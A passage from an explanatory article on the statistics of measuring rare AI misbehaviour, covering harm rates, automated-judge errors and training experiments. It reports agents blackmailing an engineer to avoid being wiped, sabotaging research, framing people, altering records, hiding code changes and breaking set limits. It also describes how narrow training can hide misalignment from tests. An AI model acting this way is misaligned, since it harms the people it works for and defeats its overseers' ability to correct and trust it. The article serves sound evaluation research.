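| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer of the requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but more of them after 1,000 samples. Each model gave about five harmful greedy answers, which left almost no basis for ranking the two.

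Llama-3.1-8B's share would be 74% whether about 232 requests had each produced one harmful answer in 10,000, for an average rate of 0.0074%, or every answer to those requests had been harmful. Readers can't tell from the share alone which of these cases, or any case in between, occurred.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model answers every request harmfully once in 10,000 times on average. About 63% of requests will produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. A second model answers a tenth of the requests harmfully 5% of the time and never answers the rest harmfully. Only 10% of requests will produce a harmful answer, but the model's average rate is 0.5%, fifty times the first model's. The second model is worse for people who send each request once, but the first will comply with far more requests from someone who can resubmit each one thousands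 of times and keep the worst answer.

For the same reason, testers can't calculate the share from the average rate. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* points out that when questions differ in difficulty, putting the average probability of a correct answer into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ can overstate how many questions get at least one correct answer in k attempts. In the example, applying this formula to the second model's average rate of 0.5% would predict a harmful answer to practically every request.

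The larger number of answers may not account for the whole increase, because the comparison also changed the temperature. Even rare errors by the judge could also inflate the share. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even for a model that never gave one. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false flags were rarer than that, at least on that model's answers.

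### Four flagged prompts for Claude 2

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how a report can leave the unit of counting unclear. According to Kaur, Anthropic used 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each at a temperature of 1, and reported four cases in which Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal.

Counting each prompt as one trial gives four events in 328, a rate of 1.2% with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the test produced 1,640 of them, five for each prompt. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its responses was worse than the refusal, there were between 4 and 20 such responses, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. If it compared an average over the five, that range may not hold. The card reports that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its responses, so harmful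 responses did cluster, but it does not give their total number.

Anthropic would have lost nothing by publishing that number. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with both an exact event count and an exact number of trials. None of the nine gave the correlation or any other measure of clustering.

### Methods that collapse when there are no events

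Testers with clustered data often use the *bootstrap*, which needs no formula for the variance. A computer draws a new set of results at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval. If every observed result is zero, every redrawn result is also zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

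Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for ordinary-looking training data that makes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, show an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. To measure how often the model showed each of eight behaviours without the extra training, they sampled four responses per prompt and had a judge score them. Their bootstrap accounted for clustering by resampling first the prompts and then the four responses within each prompt. They called the upper end of the resulting interval the elicitation floor, and a dataset passed only if the trained model's average score exceeded it.

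The untrained model scored zero on two behaviours, threatening the user and talking like someone from the nineteenth century, so both elicitation floors were zero. A single weak match after training would have exceeded them. Yet if each prompt counts as one trial, the upper bounds are 3.1% (96 prompts) and 3.6% (81 prompts).

Ye and colleagues also required at least three responses showing the behaviour after training, which excludes many chance results that the bootstrap could not. Each prompt had four responses before training and one after. If training changed nothing and only one of a prompt's five responses showed the behaviour, there would be a one-in-five chance that it was the response after training. The chance of this happening for all three of three such prompts is (1/5)³, or 0.8%.

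Clustered standard errors also shrink to zero when no events occur, because they depend on how far each result lies from the average. *Logistic regression*, which estimates how several factors jointly affect the odds of an event, fails because it works with the logarithm of the odds, and the best-fitting value for a model that never misbehaves is minus infinity. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of models that use software tools, had to leave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 out of its regression because they had no violations. For the remaining 27 models, the odds of a violation were about 11 times as high with a neutral prompt as with one that stressed ethics. That estimate therefore doesn't cover the three models with the cleanest records.

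### Giving both models the same prompts

Giving two models the same prompts removes the variation they share. Miller shows that this reduces the variance of the difference between the two rates by

2 × (covariance of the models' rates across prompts)/(number of prompts)

The covariance is positive if prompts that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for the other.

On capability tests the gain can be large. Wang considers two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Without pairing, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and combining it with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

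Pairing alone achieves much less when misbehaviour rates are close to zero. Suppose the same 10% of prompts are risky for both models and no others are. On those prompts, one model misbehaves 5% of the time and the other 10%, so their average rates are 0.5% and 1%. With one response per prompt, pairing reduces the variance by only 6%, and the number of prompts needed for 80% power falls from about 4,670 to about 4,390. Most of the variance comes from chance differences between responses to the same prompt, which pairing does not reduce.

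With 20 responses per prompt, pairing halves the variance, and about 290 prompts are enough. The test then needs about 5,700 responses from each model, compared with 4,390 at one response per prompt. Repeated sampling with paired prompts therefore suits tests in which prompts are much harder to produce than responses, such as scenarios that experts have to write by hand. If the models had different risky prompts, pairing would help less or not at all.

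In the running example, pairing would change little. If A and B got the same 500 prompts and never failed on the same one, McNemar's exact test gives the same p-value as before, 0.45. In the most favourable case, where B also failed on both prompts that A failed on, there are three discordant pairs and the p-value is 0.25.

Sampling the same prompts again doesn't solve this if the aim is to compare the models on prompts in general. Suppose only three of 50 prompts ever produce an event, and B does worse than A on all three. If each prompt counts once, the p-value is still 0.25, even after thousands of responses. As with single events, a significant difference would need a split of at least six prompts to none. More responses could establish which model misbehaves more on those three prompts, and that may be enough if the prompts describe a situation that matters in itself.

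## Errors by the automated judge

Fresh prompts and more trials reduce chance variation, but they do not correct the judge's mistakes. A judge can miss a trial in which the model misbehaved, or it can flag a harmless one. When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms distort the measured rate more than misses do, because almost every trial is harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

### What the judge's mistakes do to a small rate

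A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of true events that it flags. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless trials that it wrongly flags. If the residual rate is p, the share of trials that the judge flags is on average

observed rate = sensitivity × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. At a true misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, correct flags make up 0.45% of trials and false alarms almost 1%, so the observed rate is 1.45%. If further training halves the true rate to 0.25%, the observed rate falls only to 1.22%, a drop of about 15%.

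The smaller drop is also harder to detect. Having an 80% chance of detecting this halving requires about 9,400 trials per model with a perfect judge and about 41,700 with this one. In the running example, the same judge would flag an average of five in 500 trials for a model that never misbehaved, so all five of B's events could be false alarms.

At high rates the bias reverses, because missed events outnumber false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern in accuracy scores, which an imperfect judge inflates when they are low and deflates when they are high. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel at a true rate of 9.1%. Safety training often takes a model from above that rate to below it. If the true rate fell from 22% to 1%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the rate measured with this judge would fall from 20.6% to 1.9%, so a 22-fold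 improvement would look like an 11-fold one.

### When half of the flags are false

Content platforms faced this problem before AI developers did. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Pinterest draws a daily sample in which items are more likely to be selected if they have more views or a higher risk score from existing safety models. It then weights each item to offset its chance of selection, so favouring risky items produces more violations to count without inflating the estimated rate. In three policy areas, using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

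A vision-language model labels each sampled item, following a policy description that specialists have reviewed. Before launching a new measurement, the team checks the model's labels against the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. With 90% sensitivity, the measured prevalence would be 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. Missed violations can lower the measured rate by no more than the true rate, whereas false positives can add many times the true rate. These figures come from the formula, not from Pinterest's data, because the company keeps its absolute rates confidential.

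The team therefore tunes its labelling instructions to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping sensitivity acceptable. When the estimated prevalence rises suddenly, staff rerun the labelling on the same sample, and specialists check the flagged items that affect the estimate most, before the team accepts the rise as real.

### Correcting the measured rate

If the judge's two error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

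p = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it turns the observed 1.445% back into 0.5%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the estimator fails when the sensitivity equals the false positive rate, because the denominator is then zero. Such a judge flags harmful and harmless trials equally often, so its flags contain no information about which trials are harmful.

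Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, name two main faults of the estimator. It often gives negative rates, and it treats the test's error rates as exactly known when they are only estimates. Both faults are worst when rates are near zero. With the same judge, the estimator changes model A's 0.4% to −0.67% and model B's 1.0% to exactly zero.

The false positive rate must be known to a fraction of a percentage point. If the judge's sensitivity is 90% and the observed rate is 1.445%, the corrected rate is 1.06% for a false positive rate of 0.5%, 0.50% for 1%, and 0.05% for 1.4%. At 1.5%, the corrected rate is negative. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. With a false positive rate of 1%, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the corrected rate only from 0.50% to 0.56%.

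Testers estimate the error rates on a *calibration set* of trials that people have labelled. If the judge raises no false alarms on 300 harmless examples, then by the rule of three its false positive rate could still be as high as 1%, enough to account for every flag in a test that reports 1% misbehaviour. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 harmless examples without a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless trials, measuring that rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 harmless trials. Dobi and colleagues therefore size their validation sets mainly by the number of harmless items. They don't apply the correction until the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

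A test can also apply the correction to its limit instead of its result. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of trials the judge flags. For the example judge, a limit of 1% becomes 1.89%. This avoids negative estimates but still requires knowing the judge's error rates. If the false positive rate were really 0.5%, a model with a true failure rate of 1.5% would still be under the converted limit.

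When the true rate is near zero, correcting for the judge's errors can give a worse estimate than ignoring the judge. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the Rogan–Gladen estimator with *prediction-powered inference*, which takes the judge's rate and subtracts the average gap between its labels and people's labels on the calibration set. They prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. Their formulas give the following standard errors for the example judge at a true rate of 0.5%, when people label 1,000 randomly chosen trials and the judge labels an unlimited number.

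| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.36 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.32 |
| Human labels alone | 0.22 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight on the judge | 0.19 |

These are approximations, since 1,000 trials would contain only about five true events. Even with the best weight, unlimited automated labels improve the estimate no more than about 380 extra human labels would. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) also warn that Rogan–Gladen-type corrections are unreliable with few human labels. Their alternative restricts the judge's error rates to ranges that the labels support, which introduces some bias but reduces the variance.

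### A judge that flags nothing

A judge can also make a model look safe by missing nearly all of its faults. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, using test conversations with a Singapore coffee brand's version. A language model scored each conversation, and a separate automatic check, called the gate, decided whether the conversation passed. People then read the full transcripts, including the agent's tool calls, and recorded the faults.

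In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems and the gate caught two of them. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing. The 95% upper bound on the gate's sensitivity to such defects is about 13%. Most of the defects it missed depended on several turns of the conversation, as when an agent lost track of the cart or mishandled a customer's confirmation.

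The language model had flagged many of these problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described faults in the confirmation step or the cart, but the scoring form had no category for such faults, and the model gave 113 of those 114 conversations a low mark for "brand voice". The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so none of the notes or low marks led to a failure, and a better language model would not have changed that.

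The Rogan–Gladen estimator cannot account for missed cases when the judge flags nothing. The numerator becomes zero minus the false positive rate, so the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. Reweighting doesn't help either, because any weight multiplied by zero is still zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a result of zero flags gives no information about the true rate without separate human data.

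If the judge's sensitivity (the share of misbehaviour it catches) is known, a test with zero flags limits the true rate of misbehaviour. After 500 trials without a flag, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of *flagged* misbehaviour. Dividing by the sensitivity gives the bound on all misbehaviour, which is 0.67% for a judge that catches 90% of events and 3% for one that catches 20%. If the sensitivity could be zero, there is no bound, so applying the rule of three to the model requires a lower bound on the judge's sensitivity.

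The study covers one product. Its simulated customers acted out many of the situations the gate handled worst, so the gate's sensitivity might be higher in ordinary use. The human reviewers also made mistakes. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

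### Planting failures to measure sensitivity

Measuring the judge's sensitivity requires examples of misbehaviour, and a well-trained model may produce only a few in thousands of trials. Testers can instead insert a known misbehaviour into copies of transcripts they know are clean, then count how many the judge flags. If it flags 90 of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 82% to 95%, however rare the misbehaviour is in the model under test.

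Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six language models as judges of agents that work in electronic health records. The study started from 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. The models judged the originals and the copies separately. Another 60 copies had only harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check whether the judges reacted to editing itself.

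Judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer flagged many of the faulty runs, but comparison with the clean originals showed that they also flagged 56% of the correct ones. When the error left the final answer unchanged, they were no more likely to flag the faulty copy than the original. Judges that also saw the agent's actions and the database's responses flagged these faulty copies 81 percentage points more often than the originals, and the false-alarm rate fell to 7%. Also showing them the agent's reasoning didn't improve overall performance, and it made them worse at noticing misreported clinical values. The benchmark's original grader, which was not a language model, accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check.

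Even a judge this good would measure misbehaviour poorly when the true rate is near zero. If it caught 88% of events and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless runs, about 94% of its flags would be false at a true rate of 0.5%.

Planted failures are easy to run many times, but someone has to write them and confirm that each contains the intended fault and no other. They also measure sensitivity only to faults the tester thought of. A safety-trained model's remaining failures may be subtler than the planted ones, which would make the measured sensitivity too high.

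### Human review of flagged and unflagged trials

If people check every flag, they can remove the false alarms without estimating the false positive rate. In 10,000 trials at a true rate of 0.5%, the example judge would flag about 145, of which 45 would be genuine. That is a manageable number to check, and it falls as models improve, although false alarms keep it from dropping below about 100.

This leaves the five events that the judge missed, which are among more than 9,800 unflagged trials. Finding them by random review would take many reviews. A random sample of 300 unflagged trials would contain none of the five about 86% of the time, and finding none would still be compatible with almost 100 missed events. The share of trials with misbehaviour could then be anywhere from 0.45% to about 1.4%. Ruling out ten or more missed events would take about 2,550 reviews.

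*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks in which an agent could reach its goal only by breaking the limits it had been set. Reaching the goal therefore proved a violation, and a language model judged the remaining runs at an average cost of $0.23 each. An expert who could not see the model's verdicts checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. The expert found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones.

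The judge had flagged 331 runs and left 882 unflagged, so the team reweighted the sample to match those proportions and obtained a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of 9.5%. The 100% is uncertain because finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with violations in 5.8% of all the unflagged runs. That would mean about 51 missed violations and a sensitivity near 82%.

Their results also show why checking the flagged runs is better than correcting for the false positive rate. The judge flagged 16 (9.3%) of the 172 remaining runs by one model, Trinity Large Thinking. This was just below the estimated false positive rate, so the correction reduced the number of judged violations to zero. Reading the 16 runs would have shown how many were real violations. On an earlier calibration set labelled by five people, the same judge's false positive rate was 34.6%, which would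 have produced negative estimates for six of the eight models. Most of the false positives in that set were runs that at least one of the five people had also considered a violation.

Human reviewers need to use the same definition of an error as the judge. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers that might repeat a false claim planted by the researchers. A human review of 25 apparent false alarms, in which the judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim, found no genuine ones. The judge had found a different, real error in 22 of them, two had wrong labels, and one was unclear. Subtracting all 25 as false positives would have removed real errors from the count.

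### Where to set the threshold

Many judges give each response a score, and a threshold determines which scores count as misbehaviour. A threshold that flags only clear cases reduces false alarms but misses more misbehaviour. The table compares three invented settings, with a perfect judge for reference. The last two columns are for 10,000 trials at a true rate of 0.5%.

| Setting | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Trials per model to detect a fall from 0.5% to 0.25% | Flags | Genuine flags |
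|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 9,400 | 50 | 50 |
| Clear cases only | 60% | 0.1% | 22,600 | 40 | 30 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 41,700 | 145 | 45 |
| Anything suspicious | 98% | 3% | 90,300 | 348 | 49 |

If nobody will check the flags, the judge that misses 40% of events is the best of the three for comparing models, because it raises few false alarms. If people will check every flag, the loosest setting is better, since it finds 49 of the 50 events, though reviewers will also have to check about 300 false alarms. Relying on the cautious judge could make training look more effective than it was, a risk the table leaves out. The events this judge misses are likely to be subtle, and training may reduce subtle misbehaviour less than obvious misbehaviour.

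The threshold also affects how large an improvement appears. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied fine-tuning that makes a model's answers agree with one another. Their judge scored responses from 0 to 100, and they counted scores below 30 as misaligned. When they applied thresholds from 20 to 40 to the same scores, the average reduction in one kind of misalignment ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points. At every threshold, at least 96% of the 75 training runs showed a reduction, so the choice of threshold affected the size of the change far more than its direction. However, these models were misaligned much more often than a typical safety-trained model, and the direction may be less stable when rates are near zero.

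Changing a judge's instructions can unintentionally shift its threshold for flagging a response. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, giving the judges worked examples shifted their thresholds but did not uniformly improve their agreement with people. Three of the four judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, and the fourth did the opposite.

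Setting a very strict threshold accurately takes a lot of data, because the threshold depends on the few harmless examples with the most suspicious scores. In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* found that several methods gave more variable corrected rates at a target false positive rate of 0.5% than at 5%, especially with small samples.

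### A judge that treats two models differently

Using the same judge for both models can still bias a comparison if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose two models both misbehave in 0.5% of trials and the judge catches 90% of events from each, but it wrongly flags 1% of the first model's harmless responses and 2% of the second's. The second model could be wrongly flagged more often because it explains at length why a request is dangerous, while the first refuses in a sentence. The judge would report rates of 1.45% and 2.44%. A comparison with 3,000 trials per model would have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference even though the models are equally safe, and more trials would raise that chance.

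Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a formula for such comparisons. When misbehaviour is rare, it reduces to approximately

observed difference = difference in false positive rates + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true difference

With the example judge, a fall in the true rate from 0.5% to 0.25% lowers the observed rate by 0.22 percentage points. If the judge's false positive rate is 0.3 points higher on the new model, the observed rate rises instead, and the safer model looks worse. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the related point that you can't tell from a judge's overall accuracy whether its errors preserve, inflate or reverse a particular difference.

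Li tested whether a judge's errors differ between old and new versions of an agent, using 20 pairs of coding agents and 250 programming tasks whose automated tests showed which solutions worked. Three language models judged the same solutions. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight cases, a judge's results showed an improvement that the automated tests could not establish. In a separate customer-service test, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a habit that the official score did not count.

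Correcting the new agent's score with the judge's error rates on the old agent raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction divides any difference in the judge's errors by its sensitivity minus its false positive rate, so a weak judge magnifies the difference. Li also found that judges accepted a larger share of failed solutions from more capable agents. If the same holds for misbehaviour, a judge's sensitivity would fall as models improve, and part of the measured progress would be false.

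The judge may also favour models from its own developer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it judged its own answers, but close to last under judges from other companies.

Reviewers can remove differences in false alarms by checking every flag from both models without knowing which model produced it. Measuring differences in the judge's sensitivity requires planting failures in each model's own transcripts. If the judge catches 90% of one model's failures and 80% of the other's, detecting that gap takes about 200 planted failures per model.

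## Training experiments that ended near zero

In 2025 Anthropic published invented scenarios in which AI agents from many developers sometimes took plainly harmful actions. In the best-known one, an agent learns from company emails that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to Kutasov and colleagues. They then looked for training data that would remove such behaviour. By the end of their experiments, the rates of misbehaviour were so low that chance could explain some of the differences they report.

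### From 22% to about 1%

Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because each one gives an agent a goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. Kutasov and colleagues used three honeypot tests, for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across the three was 22% before the extra training.

Researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, collected responses to them, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these transcripts lowered the misbehaviour rate only to 15%, even though they closely matched the test.

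For the next datasets, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while collecting responses, such as a description of an AI that thinks hard about right and wrong, and deleted it before training. These responses tended to resist the temptation and also discuss the ethics of the situation. The misbehaviour rate fell to about 3% with the best of several instructions, and enlarging the dataset from 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

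A very different dataset of "difficult advice" conversations did as well with only 3 million tokens. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, so the model never faces the dilemma itself. The study's introduction gives the misbehaviour rate after this training as zero, but a later comparison implies about 1%.

The study's text doesn't state the number of trials behind these rates or the size of the error bars. The sample-size formula for comparing two models can still show which differences a test of ordinary size could detect. The table assumes that the published rates are the true rates and that trials are independent.

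| Comparison | Rates | Trials per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, and after examples of resisting | 22% and 15% | 480 |
| Examples of resisting, without and with ethical discussion | 15% and 3% | 85 |
| Smaller and larger dataset with ethical discussion | 3% and 1% | 770 |
| Before training, and after the larger dataset | 22% and 1% | 33 |

A few hundred trials per model would therefore be enough to show that ethical discussion in the examples matters, but might well be too few to detect the benefit of the larger dataset.

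### Two claims about a rate of 1%

Claude produced the difficult-advice data in six steps. In step 4 it improved the user's question, and in step 6 it rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of Claude's values more closely. To see which steps mattered, Kutasov and colleagues left them out one at a time. The misbehaviour rate was 2% without step 4, a result they describe as "within error bars" of the full recipe. It was 19% without step 6, and they credit that step with a 19-fold reduction.

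Detecting a difference between 2% and 1% takes about 2,300 trials per model. With 300 trials each, the typical counts would be six events and three, and the p-value would be about 0.5. Improving the questions might have had no effect or might have halved the remaining misbehaviour, so the experiment gives a developer no good reason to skip that step.

The evidence for step 6 is far stronger. Without it, training on the dataset barely lowered the rate, from 22% to 19%, while with it the rate fell to about 1%. About 40 trials per model are enough to tell 19% from 1%. But the ratio between them depends on a handful of events, so "from 19% to about 1%" describes the result better than "19-fold". If each model had 300 trials, the counts would be about 57 and 3, and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from roughly 6 to 95. Even with 1,000 trials each, it would run from about 10 to 40. Rounding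 adds to the uncertainty, since a rate reported as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would make 19% between 13 and 38 times as high.

The finding that 3 million tokens of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots also rests on comparing rates near 1%, since both datasets reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about that level. It would take more than 3,000 trials of each model to show that one dataset leaves less than twice as much misbehaviour as the other.

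The averages also don't show how the events divide among the three tests. An average of 1% could mean 1% on each test, or 3% on the blackmail test and 0% on the other two. The rates are also weak evidence of how the model would behave in a fourth kind of situation, however many trials the team ran, because the tests covered only three.

### How a test stops revealing problems

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures than the honeypots. Training on scenarios like the honeypots had brought the rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots close to zero, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model much better behaved in general.

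A small set of honeypots is useful because a model's behaviour in them is a clue to its behaviour in many untested situations. Training on close copies of those honeypots can change how the model acts in similar scenarios without changing how it acts elsewhere. After such training, 10,000 honeypot runs without misbehaviour would put an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of misbehaviour in similar honeypots, but would not bound the rate in other situations.

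A low honeypot rate also makes later changes harder to detect. Suppose a mistake in a later round of training doubles how often a model misbehaves everywhere, including in honeypots. If its honeypot rate had been 22%, detecting the rise to 44% would take about 70 trials before the mistake and 70 after it. If training had already lowered the rate to 1%, detecting the rise to 2% would take 2,300 trials each time. The test would give little warning, even though the honeypot rate still rose in proportion to misbehaviour elsewhere.

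Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. That score is better evidence of good behaviour in Opus 4.5 than in Haiku 4.5, because only Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios.

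Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on the cases that matter when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one jailbreak, because the test then covers most of what the developer wants to fix. They looked for other training data because they regarded failures on the honeypots as a sign of a much broader problem.

New scenarios can also restore some of the information lost when scores fall close to zero. After scores on the original blackmail test had improved, a follow-up post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog covered a broad range of simulated workplaces and described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf.

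### Training that carried over to other situations

A low score on a familiar test can also reflect a broader improvement. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall result of the experimental models on the wider assessment, although its training data contained no agents or honeypots. Because the training was so unlike either test, a narrow habit is a less likely explanation for the improvement.

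Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect from the documents and stories that Anthropic uses at the start of its safety training. Many of the stories were about ordinary conversations, and none was written to resemble the honeypots. A large, carefully constructed collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Both rates are far above zero, so about 14 trials of each model would be enough to detect the drop. This result is more trustworthy evidence that training can carry over to new situations than any of the small differences around 1%.

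The benefit also survived further training. The team took several versions of a smaller model, some trained on the documents and some not, and trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better afterwards. In a separate experiment, the team added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary harmful-request tasks. Although the tasks never required the tools, honeypot scores improved slightly faster, and the difference was statistically significant.

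None of these tests was fully independent of the research, however. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets, which they describe as one of the most important parts of the work, and tracked the honeypot rate as they did so. A researcher who keeps the version with the lowest measured rate is partly selecting for luck, even if no honeypot enters the training data. The wider assessment offers some protection, but it also covers a finite set of failures. The team says that Opus 4.5's 0% describes its results on the current tests and does not guarantee safe behaviour in other situations.

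### Scoring by the share of the gap closed

Selection becomes a larger problem when AI agents run the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, and submitted the model to a separate program for scoring.

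Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. The program measured progress on each benchmark as

share of gap closed = (new score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

where 1 is a perfect score. If a model gives acceptable answers 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, training has closed 75% of the gap. This puts benchmarks with different starting points on one scale, but it also divides all the noise in the new score by the size of the gap. When the gap is small, the result can swing wildly.

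The table gives the effect for a benchmark of 200 questions, close to the average size in the study. The last column assumes that the baseline is known exactly and that training halves the true failure rate, so the correct result is 50%.

| Failure rate before training | Failures in 200 questions | Effect of one changed answer | Standard error of the share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1 point | 6 points |
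| 10% | 20 | 5 points | 15 points |
| 1% | 2 | 50 points | 50 points |

If a model fails twice before training, one failure afterwards counts as closing 50% of the gap, and three failures count as widening it by 50%. If training did nothing and the true rate stayed at 1%, the model would still have a 13% chance of finishing the test without a failure, and the method would then appear to have closed the whole gap. If the model has no failures before training, the formula divides by zero.

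Chen and colleagues avoided the worst of this by leaving out any benchmark on which the untrained model already scored 0.9 or more. They also required at least 25 separately graded cases. These rules are sensible, but they confine the study to failures that were still common. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the work that some failures may be too rare for any benchmark to measure. The automated researchers' success is therefore no evidence that they could reduce a misbehaviour rate from 1% to 0.5%, or that anyone could detect the reduction.

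The program combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the corresponding root. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so an agent could not win by doing well on two benchmarks and scoring nothing on a third. The drawback is that noise on the weakest benchmark affects the score most. With shares of 80%, 80% and 5%, the geometric mean is 32%. If luck raises the 5% to 10%, the geometric mean rises to 40%, whereas an ordinary average would rise by less than two points.

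### The best of 150 noisy scores

The agents tried roughly 150 methods for a typical failure, and the study reports the score of the one that did best. Chen and colleagues say this number is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". If all 150 methods were equally good and their measured scores were normally distributed around the true value, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 3 points, that is about 8 points. The methods differed in quality and improved over time, so luck probably raised the reported score by less than that.

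When misbehaviour is rare, the same kind of selection can produce a clean result. If 150 trained models all misbehave in 1% of trials and each gets 300 trials, about seven will show no misbehaviour, and a developer who picks one of those seven has a model no safer than the rest. The rule of three does not hold for a model chosen this way. A Bonferroni correction for 150 models raises the upper bound for a clean result from 3/n to about 8/n, so 500 clean trials would bound the chosen model's rate at 1.6% instead of 0.6%. Running 500 new trials of the chosen model alone is usually better, because the ordinary bound applies to them.

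Repeating the whole search doesn't remove the bias. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap in one run, and the best methods from several runs averaged 85%. The similarity suggests that the search reliably finds good methods. But each run's figure is the highest of many noisy scores, so their average is also too high.

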